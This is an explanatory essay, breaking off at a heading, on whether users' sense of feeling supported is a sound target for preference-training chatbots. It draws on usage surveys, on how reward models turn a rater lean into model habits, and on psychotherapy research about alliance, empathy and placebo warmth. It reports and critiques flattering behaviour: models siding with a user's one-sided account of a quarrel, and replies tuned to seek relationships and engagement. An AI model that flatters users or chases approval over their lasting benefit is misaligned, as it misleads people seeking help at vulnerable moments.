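# Whether felt support is a valid target for training helpful AI models

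## The question and what a valid target must do

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about code and office work, and many also bring them personal troubles like a bereavement, a failing marriage or a choice between two jobs. Companies train the large language models behind these chatbots largely on people's ratings of replies, which makes highly rated kinds of reply more common. When the subject is a personal trouble, the rating depends largely on whether the reply makes the reader feel understood and cared for. Whether developers should train for that feeling is partly a psychological question, and psychotherapists have argued for decades over how much of a treatment's effect comes from it.

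Suppose a woman tells a model that her sister called her selfish for leaving their mother's birthday lunch early, that her sister always does this, and that the messages keep coming. The model could reply that this sounds very hurtful, that she did nothing wrong, and that her sister is plainly the one with the problem. Or it could say that this sounds very hurtful, then ask what her sister had hoped for from the lunch and whether something older lies behind the word "selfish". Both replies acknowledge her feelings and comfort her, but only the first adds endorsement, which means siding with the user's account of what happened or who was at fault.

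It isn't clear that she would rate the agreeing reply higher, though most people would guess so. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The model answered each post three times, with no special instruction, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. The friend and therapist replies both offered more comfort than the plain ones. The friend replies also endorsed the poster's account more often and offered fewer other ways of seeing it, while the therapist replies endorsed it less often and offered more alternatives. Ninety-four American adults then rated a sample of the replies for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The friend replies averaged 2.87 and the therapist replies 2.78, a difference well inside the half-point margin that the researchers had set in advance as too small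 to matter. But these raters were reading about strangers' troubles, and someone in the middle of a quarrel may value an ally more than an onlooker does.

It is harder to say which reply would help her, and Chi and colleagues did not measure it. The model has only her account. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) lists this as a common failing of Claude, which sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. But the sister may really have been cruel for years, in which case agreement is accurate and might steady someone who has learned to doubt herself. Her situation a month later would settle the matter: whether the sisters are speaking, whether she is sleeping, and whether she regrets what she sent.

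### Felt support and benefit

Felt support is a user's sense, during or just after a conversation, of being understood, cared for and helped. Benefit is a lasting improvement in the user's life, such as fewer symptoms, better functioning, sounder decisions or better relationships.

By the time the woman puts down her phone, she either feels supported or doesn't. Benefit takes weeks to show, and it can conflict with how she feels that evening. In *Position*, which urges companies to offer a mode optimized for long-term well-being, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give the example of an athlete whose training hurts but who is proud of the result.

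Felt support and actual benefit also differ in who can judge them. Only the user can report whether she felt understood, and it is hard to see how she could be mistaken about it. She can easily be mistaken about whether the conversation did her good, and her sister, her doctor or her bank statement may be a better source. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because researchers usually measure depression with a questionnaire that the patient fills in. The same person therefore often supplies both scores, and a good mood on the day can affect both. But the two scores still measure different things. A depression questionnaire asks about sleep, appetite and interest over the past fortnight, not about the helper, whereas a rating of felt support is a judgement of the helper and the conversation.

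Feeling less alone for an hour has some value in itself, even without clinical evidence. The dispute is over the narrower question of whether felt support can serve as a proxy for benefit (something measured in place of what one cares about) and then as a target (a quantity that training pushes a model to increase).

### How many people use models this way

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support range from a tenth to nearly half, and much of the difference comes from whom researchers survey and what they count. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports one of the lowest figures. In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% said they use them for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share who get emotional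 support at one in five among adults under 30. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a figure of 27% among American adult internet users, but it also counts people who chat with a model to amuse themselves.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of 2,028 adults in Britain had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps, so the training of ordinary assistants is what matters here. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported that, among adults who already use generative AI, nearly a third had sought emotional support or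 other help with mental health from it, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* brings together surveys with figures from 24% to 47% for the general adult population; among 499 Americans with a past or present mental health condition, the figure was 49%.

Use among the young seems to be growing. In early 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice* surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 on whether they had ever asked generative AI for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous. Chi and colleagues report that more than one in eight had. In June 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) reported a later figure of 19.2% for American youth.

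Company records measure conversations or messages instead of people. In a sample from March and April 2026, Anthropic found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations, or some 38,000, and that 12% of those concerned relationships. OpenAI uses a broader category, "self-expression", which covers casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection. According to OpenAI figures reported by Newsday, this category made up 9% of ChatGPT messages in June 2026, more than double its share in August 2024.

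All of this measures use. When users report on the quality of the support, they mostly report felt support. In the Elon survey, 59% of those who use AI for social or emotional purposes agreed that it gives them the support they need, and 43% agreed that it understands them as a person. In the same group, 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. These answers are not evidence that anything in their lives got better or worse.

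### How approval becomes training

A language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing, which makes it fluent without making it a good assistant. Preference training comes afterwards. People read two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving every reply a score *s*. In the usual formulation, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

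P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores from the reward model mean a person is equally likely to prefer either reply, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one. Developers then have the language model write many replies, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the language model's starting behaviour. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from people's comparisons of replies.

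A small lean among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose that, 55 times in 100, raters prefer the reply that agrees with the woman. The formula turns this into a score lead of 0.2. If training runs to its optimum, the odds of the agreeing reply grow by a factor of e^(0.2/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. With β at 0.05, that factor is about 55, so a model that was equally likely to write either reply before training writes the agreeing one roughly 98 times in 100 afterward. Nothing in this calculation refers to the sister. Real training is messier, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

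Approval can come from paid raters or from users. Raters judge replies to messages that somebody else wrote, so they have to guess what would feel supportive to that person. Companies can also collect users' own reactions. For example, every reply on Claude's website has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

Such reactions are far more plentiful than measurements of later outcomes because each takes only a few seconds. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants talked to a model every weekday for four weeks, and 1,996 of them produced 37,556 ratings of how engaging it was. A well-being questionnaire at the end of such a month yields one number for each person still taking part, and about a tenth had dropped out. That number reflects some twenty conversations and whatever else happened to the person in the meantime. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem because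 a longer delay makes it harder to work out which reply contributed to the outcome. They say that training drifts toward whatever signal is most plentiful, and that usage-based pricing and customer-retention targets push it the same way.

Often nobody takes the later measurement. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show how people acted on the guidance they received, and proposes follow-up interviews. An early rating can mislead even as a forecast of later approval. In the first conversation of the British experiment, participants rated versions of the model that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions that avoided one. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had narrowed to 4 points.

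### The argument from psychotherapy

There is nevertheless a serious case for training on felt support. Each school of therapy has its own specific techniques, such as graded exposure to a feared situation, but differences in outcome tend to be small when researchers compare established therapies. Studies repeatedly find a modest correlation between recovery and ingredients that the schools share, known as common factors. These include the alliance (the patient's bond with the therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy), perceived empathy (how well the patient feels understood), and expectancy (how much the patient expects the treatment to help).

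All of these lie largely in the patient's experience. By definition, perceived empathy does not require the helper to understand or feel anything, so a model could provide it even if it lacks feelings. A model is available at three in the morning and costs little, and some people tell Claude that they came to it because they could not find or afford a professional. If feeling understood accounts for much of therapy's benefit, a model that makes people feel understood should provide some of that benefit too. Preference training is good at producing this feeling. A developer who waits for a slower and purer measure withholds help in the meantime. Respect matters too, because the woman knows her own life better than any rater or company does, and anyone who overrules her on what helped her needs a good reason.

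The argument is strong, but it rests on several unstated assumptions. It equates felt support with alliance, which is broader. A patient who is fond of her therapist but has never agreed to face the thing she fears has only part of an alliance. The argument also assumes that what accompanies recovery causes it, and that findings about human therapists apply to software. Those findings come from therapists who weren't trained to maximize a rating, and they may not hold for a system that developers tune to maximize one.

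### Four conditions

For felt support to be a valid target, four things have to be true.

1. Felt support predicts benefit. People who feel more supported should, on average, be better off later. The usual measure is the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0 the two quantities have no straight-line relation, and at 1 they rise in perfect step. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so an *r* of 0.3 accounts for 9%.

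2. Raising felt support causes benefit. A correlation cannot establish this. A patient who is already recovering may warm to her therapist because she is recovering, and a person with good friends may both feel understood easily and get well fast. A randomized trial gets around the problem by letting chance decide who receives what, as Kirk and colleagues did when they assigned people to more or less relationship-seeking versions of one model. Researchers often report the result as a standardized difference *d*, the gap between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average person in the treated group does better than about 69% of the comparison group.

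3. Both of these hold when a model supplies the support. Patients in therapy research mostly sat with a trained person who had agreed to see them and who would remember them the following week. Comfort from software may count for less or wear off sooner, or it may take the place of a call to a friend. It may also work better for some people: 39% of the users in the Elon survey had told an AI things that they would not tell anyone else.

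4. Both survive strong optimization. Among ordinary therapists, a higher rating probably reflects better listening for the most part. Training searches for anything that raises the score, and taking the woman's side is a shorter route to a high rating than understanding the quarrel.

The proper use of felt support depends on which condition fails. If felt support predicts benefit but does not cause it, developers can still use it as a measure, but not as a training target. If it causes benefit between people but the effect does not carry over to models, therapists should cultivate it, but developers have no reason to do the same. If only the last condition fails, training gently toward felt support would help users but training hard toward it could hurt them, and developers would have to find out where the harm begins.

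## How strongly alliance, empathy and expectancy predict recovery

Psychotherapy researchers have asked patients about both their therapists and their symptoms since the 1970s, so they have far more evidence than anyone else on whether people who feel supported go on to recover. They began partly to explain why therapies with incompatible theories of the mind had long seemed to work about equally well.

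### From the Dodo bird to the contextual model

In 1936, the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig observed that different psychotherapies seemed equally effective and suggested that they probably worked through something they had in common. He compared them to the runners in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, whose race ends when the Dodo declares everybody a winner. Psychologists still call the claim of equal effectiveness the Dodo bird verdict. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) traces modern versions of the idea to Jerome Frank. In a 1961 book, Frank named four things he thought all therapies share: a working relationship, an explanation that makes the treatment credible, a set of procedures, and a setting that people associate with healing.

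The best-developed version today is the contextual model of the American psychologist Bruce Wampold. *How important are the common factors in psychotherapy?* (Wampold, 2015) describes therapy as starting with a bond between patient and therapist, which patients seem to form or fail to form quickly. People judge whether a face looks trustworthy within a tenth of a second, and more patients quit after the first session than at any other point. Once the bond exists, therapy can help in three ways.

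One is the real relationship, a personal connection in which patient and therapist are genuine with each other and see each other as they are. A patient can admit to an affair or a shameful feeling without losing the therapist. Wampold expects this to help people most when their other relationships are few or chaotic, and he cites evidence that loneliness is comparable to smoking as a risk for early death.

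Therapy also works through expectation. Patients tend to arrive demoralized by failed attempts to solve their problem, and they understand it in a way that makes it seem unsolvable. The therapist offers a different explanation and tasks for dealing with the problem. A patient who accepts the explanation starts to believe that the tasks will help and that she can do them.

The last route is healthy action, which specific techniques encourage. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) gets patients to question hopeless thoughts and change the habits that go with them, and interpersonal therapy gets them to improve their relationships. Advocates of a technique usually say that it repairs a particular fault behind the disorder, in which case therapies with better techniques should get better results. Wampold thinks a technique helps if it gets the patient to do something healthy, whether or not it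 repairs a particular fault. If he is right, all therapies with a believable explanation and a sensible set of tasks should work about equally well.

Felt support belongs mainly to the real relationship, so even under this theory it accounts for only part of recovery. Laska, Gurman and Wampold (2014), in *Expanding the Lens of Evidence-Based Practice in Psychotherapy*, call it a misunderstanding of their position to think that a relationship with a therapist is enough. In an interview, Wampold described supportive therapies in which the patient sits with an empathic therapist but gets no explanation or plan. He said these do a lot more than nothing, but help less with the problem the patient came with than therapies that provide both.

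### Alliance

Researchers usually measure the alliance with a short questionnaire. Patients fill it in most often, but therapists, relatives and outside observers sometimes do too. Among the example items that Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018) give in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare" is close to felt support, while "We agree on what is important for me to work on" is about goals. The researchers counted 39 such questionnaires, and even the established ones share less than half of their variance.

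Flückiger and colleagues pooled 295 independent samples with more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299), so alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome. If both scores follow bell curves, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation was almost the same in 23 samples of internet-based therapy. Four earlier meta-analyses, the first from 1991, found fairly similar correlations, between 0.21 and 0.28.

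Only a little of the link between alliance and outcome seems to come from contented patients giving high marks on both questionnaires. Flückiger and colleagues broke the results down by who supplied each score, using adjusted correlations that are slightly lower than the overall one. The correlation was 0.25 when patients rated the alliance and 0.22 when observers did. It was 0.25 when patients reported the outcome and 0.23 when the outcome came from sources such as days of sobriety or readmission to hospital.

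When the rating is made makes more difference. Ratings from the last few sessions correlated 0.30 with outcome, but those from the first five correlated only 0.22, which accounts for a little under 5% of the variation in outcome. By the end of treatment, patients know whether they are better, and that may influence what they think of the therapist. The lower figure is therefore the relevant one for forecasting outcome from a current rating.

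The link also varies with the patients. The correlation was 0.32 for borderline personality disorder, which accounts for 10% of the variation in outcomes, but only 0.15 for eating disorders and 0.14 for substance use, which account for about 2% each. The link was also relatively weak for dropout and risky behaviour (about 3% of the variation), but those figures came almost entirely from patients with substance use problems, so the weakness may be due to the type of patient rather than the outcome measured.

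### Perceived empathy

The figures for empathy are similar. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome, which again accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome. The confidence interval was wider, from 0.23 to 0.33, and results differed considerably between studies. An earlier analysis of 59 samples (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) found a correlation of 0.31.

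Some of these studies asked clients, therapists or observers how empathic the therapist seemed. Others tested empathic accuracy, meaning whether the therapist had read the client correctly. The impressions predicted outcome better than the accuracy tests. This favors felt support as a predictor, because it suggests that the sense of being understood carries information that a test of actual understanding doesn't capture. But impressions can also reflect how well therapy is already going, which accuracy tests are less likely to do. Observers' impressions also predicted outcome better than the accuracy tests, and relief from symptoms can't color them as it might a client's, but observers can still notice when a session is going well.

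An empathic reflection is a remark that restates what the client seems to be feeling or trying to express. In a later meta-analysis, *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) pooled 43 samples and found virtually no relation between the presence of such remarks and how well therapy worked, whether measured within the session, just after it or at the end of treatment. They think the benefit depends on whether the therapist picks the right moment and adjusts when the client signals that the remark didn't fit. "This sounds very hurtful", which began both replies to the woman who left the birthday lunch, is an empathic reflection. Such a remark is easy to produce and easy for a rater to recognize, but on this evidence its presence alone predicts very little about how well therapy works.

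Empathy and alliance also overlap a good deal. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis of 53 studies, reports that alliance ratings correlated 0.50 with perceived empathy and 0.59 with perceived genuineness. When the same person rates all three, the questionnaires may be measuring one general impression of the therapist.

### Expectancy

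Expectancy differs from alliance and empathy because a patient can have it before meeting the therapist. Constantino, Ametrano and Greenberg, in *Clinician Interventions and Participant Characteristics That Foster Adaptive Patient Expectations for Psychotherapy* (2012), describe the most widely used measure, the Credibility/Expectancy Questionnaire. Only the patient can answer its questions, three of which cover how much the patient expects to gain and three how credible the treatment seems.

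Meta-analysts usually report the link between expectancy and outcome as a standardized difference *d*, which converts to a correlation by r = d / √(d² + 4). The first large analysis covered 8,016 patients in 46 samples and used expectancy scores from before treatment or the first session. It found a *d* of 0.24, or a correlation of 0.12, which explains little more than 1% of the variation in outcome. A 2018 update by Constantino and colleagues found a *d* of 0.36, or a correlation of about 0.18, which explains about 3%. According to Effectiveness Bank's *Patients Who Expect the Best Are More Likely to Get It*, the reviewers concluded that therapists should regularly assess patients' expectations and, where needed, raise them realistically.

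Some evidence supports the word "realistically." Several studies from before 1980 found the best outcomes among patients whose expectations were neither very high nor very low. In a laboratory study that Constantino and colleagues describe, anxious participants with high expectations did well only if a warm, enthusiastic therapist explained the treatment, while those with low expectations did well only with a cooler therapist. This was a single experiment with people who were not in real therapy, but it gives some reason to doubt that more warmth and optimism suits everyone.

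Expectancy is also linked to the other factors. In one study of CBT for anxiety, patients who expected to improve more did more of their homework, and those who did more homework improved more in the early weeks. In other studies, patients with higher expectations formed better alliances, and a rupture in the alliance lowered patients' expectations.

### Whether technique matters

The choice of technique has mattered less in this kind of research than most people would expect. In 1997 Wampold and colleagues gathered nearly 300 direct comparisons between therapies that were intended to work. Laska and colleagues report that significant differences appeared about as often as they would by chance, and that the true average difference was at most about 0.20 standard deviations. They argue that other reviews find larger differences because researchers often compare a favoured therapy with a weak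 one. In one trial for trauma after car accidents, for example, therapists in the supportive condition gave little advice, avoided encouraging patients to drive, and told any patient who asked about a particular trip to listen to her body.

A trial like that is more useful for testing what happens when a helper offers sympathy but withholds guidance, which is closer to the question about felt support, than for comparing serious therapies, which it does poorly. Cuijpers and colleagues collected meta-analyses from 2010 onwards, some of which cover roughly this sort of treatment. For depression, nondirective supportive therapy, in which the therapist listens and encourages but teaches nothing, did slightly worse than other therapies (*d* = −0.20). For psychotic disorders, befriending did worse than other therapies (−0.37), while supportive counselling did just as well (0.00). So in several conditions,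 sympathy without much technique provides most of the benefit of other therapies. Even these modest gaps may be overestimates, because researchers tend to get better results with therapies they believe in.

Cuijpers and colleagues doubt that the trials could have detected realistic differences. They estimate that a gap of 0.24 is about the smallest that would matter to a depressed patient, and that a trial would need 548 patients to detect it. Across 46 trials that compared CBT with another therapy for depression, the average was 52 patients, enough to detect only a gap of 0.79 or more. Pooling small trials helps, but only 22% of 289 trials of therapy for depression had a low risk of bias.

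Component studies compare a therapy with a version that has a component removed or added. In 1996, Jacobson and colleagues gave some depressed patients full cognitive therapy and others only its behavioural part, in which patients plan and carry out more activities. They expected the full version to work better, but the behavioural part did about as well, both at the end of treatment and later. Ahn and Wampold found the same pattern across 27 such studies in 2001. A 2013 analysis of 66 studies again found no loss from removing a component, but it did find a small gain from adding one. A later analysis of 16 studies of depression found that full treatments beat reduced ones by 0.21. The samples were again far too small, with all but one of those 16 studies having less than a fifth of the patients it needed. Cuijpers and colleagues also object to averaging across components at all, since many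 useless components could hide the effect of a few essential ones.

How well therapists carry out a technique also seems to matter little. In the figures Laska and colleagues cite, adherence (how closely the therapist follows the manual) accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in outcome, and rated competence in the method for 0.5%. Trials probably understate both effects, because researchers select, train and supervise therapists to work in much the same way.

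Therapists differ in their results even when they deliver the same treatment. Wampold reports an effect size of 0.35 for differences between therapists in clinical trials and 0.55 in ordinary practice. Better therapists form good alliances with a wide range of patients, including difficult ones. They also express more doubt about their own work and spend more time practising skills outside sessions.

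Technique matters most clearly for certain fears. Laska and colleagues, who otherwise argue against special ingredients, accept that people with specific phobias or panic disorder, and possibly social phobia, improve only if they face what they fear, whether in a clinic, in imagination or in daily life. Frank himself agreed that some anxious patients have to stop avoiding what they fear.

The evidence for other conditions is less settled. In the meta-analyses that Cuijpers and colleagues collected, trauma-focused CBT outperformed other therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder by an effect size of 0.48, and CBT for eating disorders outperformed other therapies by 0.31. But Laska and colleagues point to present-centred therapy, which researchers devised as a comparison treatment for trauma patients. It includes no exposure or work on thoughts, yet it matched the established treatments once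 therapists were properly trained in it. For depression, the differences between serious therapies are mostly small and uncertain.

### The claim of 40% against 1%

Popular summaries reduce this evidence to competing percentages. Seba.Health's *How Important Are the Common Factors in Psychotherapy?* attributes about 40% of the variation in outcome to common factors and 1% to specific ingredients. The Australian Psychological Society's *The power of empathy* repeats an older figure of 30% for common factors, from a pie chart published by the psychologist Michael Lambert in 1992. Lambert attributed 40% to events outside therapy, 15% to expectancy and 15% to technique. Cuijpers and colleagues say these were rough impressions from the literature, with no data behind the exact numbers. Published estimates for technique alone range from 1% to 15%, according to *Development and Validation of the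 Psychotherapeutic Effectiveness Attribution Questionnaire (PEAQ-12)*, a paper on what people believe makes therapy work.

The 40% appears to come from adding up rows in a table like the one that Laska and colleagues published:

| Factor | Studies | *d* | Share of variation in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on goals, and collaboration | 15 | 0.72 | 11.5% |
| Empathy | 59 | 0.63 | 9.0% |
| Alliance | 190 | 0.57 | 7.5% |
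| Positive regard | 18 | 0.56 | 7.3% |
| Genuineness | 16 | 0.49 | 5.7% |
| Differences between therapists | 46 | 0.46 | 5.0% |
| Differences between treatments | 295 | under 0.20 | under 1.0% |
| Competence in the method | 18 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Adherence to the manual | 28 | 0.04 | under 0.1% |
| Removing or adding a component | 30 | 0.01 | 0.0% |

The first six rows add up to 46%. Adding them would make sense only if the factors were unrelated, and they plainly aren't. Agreement on goals is part of the definition of alliance, and therapists differ partly because some of them form better alliances. The size of the error is easy to estimate. If *k* factors each correlate *r* with outcome and *ρ* with one another, then together they account for

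k·r² / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

of the variation. The five relationship factors at the top of the table add up to 41%. Suppose that each pair correlates 0.5, as alliance and empathy do. The divisor is then 3, and the joint share falls to about 14%. Listing more factors of the same kind barely helps, because with these numbers the total could never pass about 16%, however long the list.

The 1% figure measures only how much outcomes vary with which of two active treatments a patient receives. If two painkillers relieve headaches equally well, the choice between them explains none of the variation in relief, even though both drugs work. Two therapies can likewise produce equal outcomes because both use effective techniques. The figures for alliance instead come from differences among patients in treatment, some of whom get on better with their therapists than others do. Setting 40% beside 1% therefore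 compares an inflated total for one kind of quantity with a single value of another.

Adherence and competence make a fairer comparison with alliance, because their figures also come from correlations across patients in treatment. Alliance explains 7.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 0.5% or less for adherence and competence. Supporters of common factors could cite this comparison, but they would have to acknowledge that technique varies little in trials where every therapist follows the same manual. If every patient received a technique equally, it would explain none of the variation in outcomes, even if nobody would recover without it.

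Another method compares average improvement instead of variation. Using it in 2012, Cuijpers and colleagues estimated that about 33% of depressed patients' improvement occurs without therapy, plain supportive counselling adds 50%, and a specific therapy adds the other 17%. By those figures, technique accounts for about a quarter of the improvement that therapy adds. They warn against relying on this split because most of the trials were at risk of bias and the researchers' loyalties to particular therapies strongly affected the results.

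They argue more broadly that equal results across all therapies would not prove the common-factors theory. Depression affects thinking, behaviour and relationships together, so a therapy that improves one of these may improve the others, and different techniques could produce the same result in different ways. They also say that nobody has yet shown that any factor, common or specific, causes recovery.

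Supporters of common factors had answered part of this before Cuijpers and colleagues wrote. Laska and colleagues argue that their theory predicted the ties, whereas advocates of special techniques explain them away afterwards by saying that the therapists did the treatment badly or that the patients were unusually difficult. The complaint is fair, but it applies to both sides. When a comparison finds a winner, supporters of common factors tend to say that the losing therapy was a sham or that the researchers had a favourite. The sham explanation does not work for a meta-analysis of trauma treatments in which eye movement desensitization and reprocessing (where patients recall the trauma while making guided eye movements) beat CBT by 0.43, because both are serious therapies with trained practitioners.

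Norcross and Lambert, in *Evidence-Based Therapy Relationships*, make the more modest claim that the relationship explains why patients improve or fail to improve as much as the treatment method does, and that the two act together. *Healing in a Social Context* goes further and calls the division between common and specific factors artificial, because a therapist cannot deliver a technique without a relationship, and the common factors include the patient's willingness to accept the technique and carry it out. This is a good reply to the claim that technique alone explains recovery, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to train a model on the common factors alone. For example, a patient's alliance score partly reflects her agreement to carry out the technique, such as getting into a lift she has avoided for years.

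## Whether making people feel supported makes them better

Patients who feel understood tend to recover somewhat more, but that link could appear even if feeling understood did nothing.

### Other ways to get the correlation

Patients may warm to a therapist because they are already recovering, and early improvement strongly predicts how treatment turns out. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, cite a meta-analysis in which early improvement correlated 0.40 with the result at the end of treatment, compared with about 0.22 for early ratings of the alliance between patient and therapist. If feeling better makes patients like their therapists even a little more, some of the alliance's predictive power comes from that early improvement.

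Some patients, such as those with loyal friends, a steady job and a trusting nature, may also find it easy both to bond and to recover. If such a trait correlates *a* with alliance and *b* with recovery, and nothing else connects the two, then alliance and recovery will correlate *a* × *b*. A single trait would need correlations of about 0.53 with each to produce the observed 0.28. Those are high correlations for one trait, though several weaker ones could produce the same result together. One obvious candidate is how ill the patient was at the start. In Flückiger and colleagues' data, a better early alliance correlated 0.27 with having fewer symptoms at the end, and 0.22 after adjustment for symptoms at the start. Initial severity therefore explains some of the link but not most of it.

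Some patients give generous ratings on every questionnaire, which could also create a correlation. This seems to explain little of the overall link, but it matters more in studies where patients rate both the alliance and their symptoms at every session.

### Following the same patients from session to session

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing each patient with herself. They check whether she has fewer symptoms than usual in the week after a session she rated better than usual. Her friends, her job and her trusting nature are much the same from week to week, so they can't explain the difference.

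Flückiger and colleagues did this with 17 datasets from nine countries, covering 5,350 patients. They looked only at the first seven sessions and applied the same statistical model to every dataset. Patients usually rated their symptoms just before a session and the alliance just after it. In simplified form, the model was:

S(next session) = β₀ + β₁ · A(this session) + β₂ · S(this session) + error

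Here A is the patient's alliance rating and S is her symptom score, both in units of her own usual variation. The β₂ term accounts for the possibility that she rated the alliance highly because she already felt better before the session. The estimate for β₁ was −0.065 (95% confidence interval −0.092 to −0.038), so an alliance rating one standard deviation above a patient's usual was followed by symptoms about a fifteenth of a standard deviation lower at the next session.

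The reverse effect was more than twice as large. When patients arrived with worse symptoms than usual, they rated the alliance lower afterwards, with a coefficient of −0.148 (−0.215 to −0.081). But the two numbers aren't quite comparable. Patients rated the alliance about 50 minutes after rating their symptoms, so a bad mood that day could worsen both ratings. They didn't rate their symptoms again until a week later, which left more time for any effect of the alliance to fade and for other things to happen.

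Flückiger and colleagues interpret the results as an upward spiral in which a better alliance brings relief and relief improves the alliance. This effect seems to be weaker for patients with more severe symptoms, who most need it. Flückiger and colleagues estimate that the coefficient of −0.065 would strengthen to about −0.09 for a patient whose alliance was generally one standard deviation above average, and weaken to about −0.04 for one whose symptoms were generally one standard deviation worse.

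This is fairly good evidence that alliance has some effect of its own, and that the effect over a single week is small. It doesn't rule out other causes. If the woman from the birthday lunch made up with her sister on a Monday, she might enjoy Tuesday's session more and also sleep better the week after. The results also varied a good deal between datasets, and the researchers left out an eighteenth dataset whose estimates lay up to eight standard deviations from the average. But the method also misses any benefit that stays constant, because a patient who feels well supported every week has no better and worse sessions to compare.

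Flückiger and colleagues also describe a 2014 study by Weiss, Kivity and Huppert, who had patients with panic disorder rate the alliance before and after each session. The ratings rose during sessions and fell between them, so at least some of what patients felt at the end of one session had worn off by the next.

Cuijpers and colleagues list the evidence needed to show that any ingredient of therapy causes recovery. The ingredient has to change before the outcome does, more of it should bring more improvement, no third factor should explain both, and there should be a sound theory of how it works. There should also be experiments in which researchers deliberately change the ingredient.

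### Sham acupuncture with a warm or a neutral practitioner

An experimenter can decide how a practitioner behaves, though not whether a patient feels understood. Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) varied practitioners' behavior in *Components of placebo effect*, a study of 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic disorder of abdominal pain and disturbed digestion. A third of the patients were put on a waiting list. The rest had sham acupuncture twice a week for three weeks, with needles that retract into the handle instead of piercing the skin.

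The researchers randomly assigned these patients to a neutral practitioner or a warm one. The neutral practitioner spent less than five minutes on the first meeting, said they had been told not to converse, placed the needles and left the room for 20 minutes. The warm practitioner began with a 45-minute conversation about the patient's symptoms, her life and what she thought her illness meant. The practitioner listened actively, expressed sympathy, paused for 20 seconds of thoughtful silence and spoke of good past results with the treatment. The same four acupuncturists played both roles, and the researchers barred them from teaching relaxation or offering CBT or counselling, any of which might have helped by itself.

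| After three weeks | Waiting | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients reporting adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Patients reporting moderate or substantial improvement | 3% | 20% | 37% |
| Average fall in symptom severity (500-point scale) | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Average gain in quality of life (100-point scale) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

The warm and neutral groups differed in symptom severity by a *d* of about 0.5. The neutral treatment was not clearly better than waiting on severity or quality of life, so nearly all of the benefit on those measures came with the warmth. Kaptchuk and colleagues note that the share of warm-group patients with adequate relief was similar to the share who respond in trials of drugs for the condition. The share remained 61% among those who stayed on sham acupuncture for another three weeks.

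It is harder to tell which part of the warm practitioners' behavior worked, because they gave more time, sympathy and confidence all at once. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”*, a paper on warmth and competence in doctors, points out that the warm script also made the practitioner seem more competent. The script may also have affected what patients expected. After six weeks, 84% of the warm group still believed they were getting real acupuncture, compared with 56% of the neutral group. The neutral script was also colder than ordinary medical care. A practitioner who says he isn't allowed to talk may put patients off, so part of the gap may reflect the harm done by coldness.

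The acupuncturists knew which script they were following. Critics responding to *Components of placebo effect* pointed out that they could also have pressed the blunt needle harder on the skin in one group than in the other. Kaptchuk and colleagues recorded every session on video, and raters judged that 97% of a random sample followed the script, but needle pressure would be hard to see on film.

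Patients also reported every outcome themselves. Kaptchuk and colleagues chose irritable bowel syndrome partly because they expected such effects to show up most easily in an illness defined by symptoms. They couldn't tell whether anything had changed in the gut or whether patients had started paying less attention to it. *Healing in a Social Context* cites evidence that placebos can alter physiology as well as reported symptoms in some conditions, but this trial didn't measure physiology. Still, less pain is a benefit to someone in pain, however it comes about. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to showing that supportive treatment causes improvement.

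### Kindly professors and trained therapists

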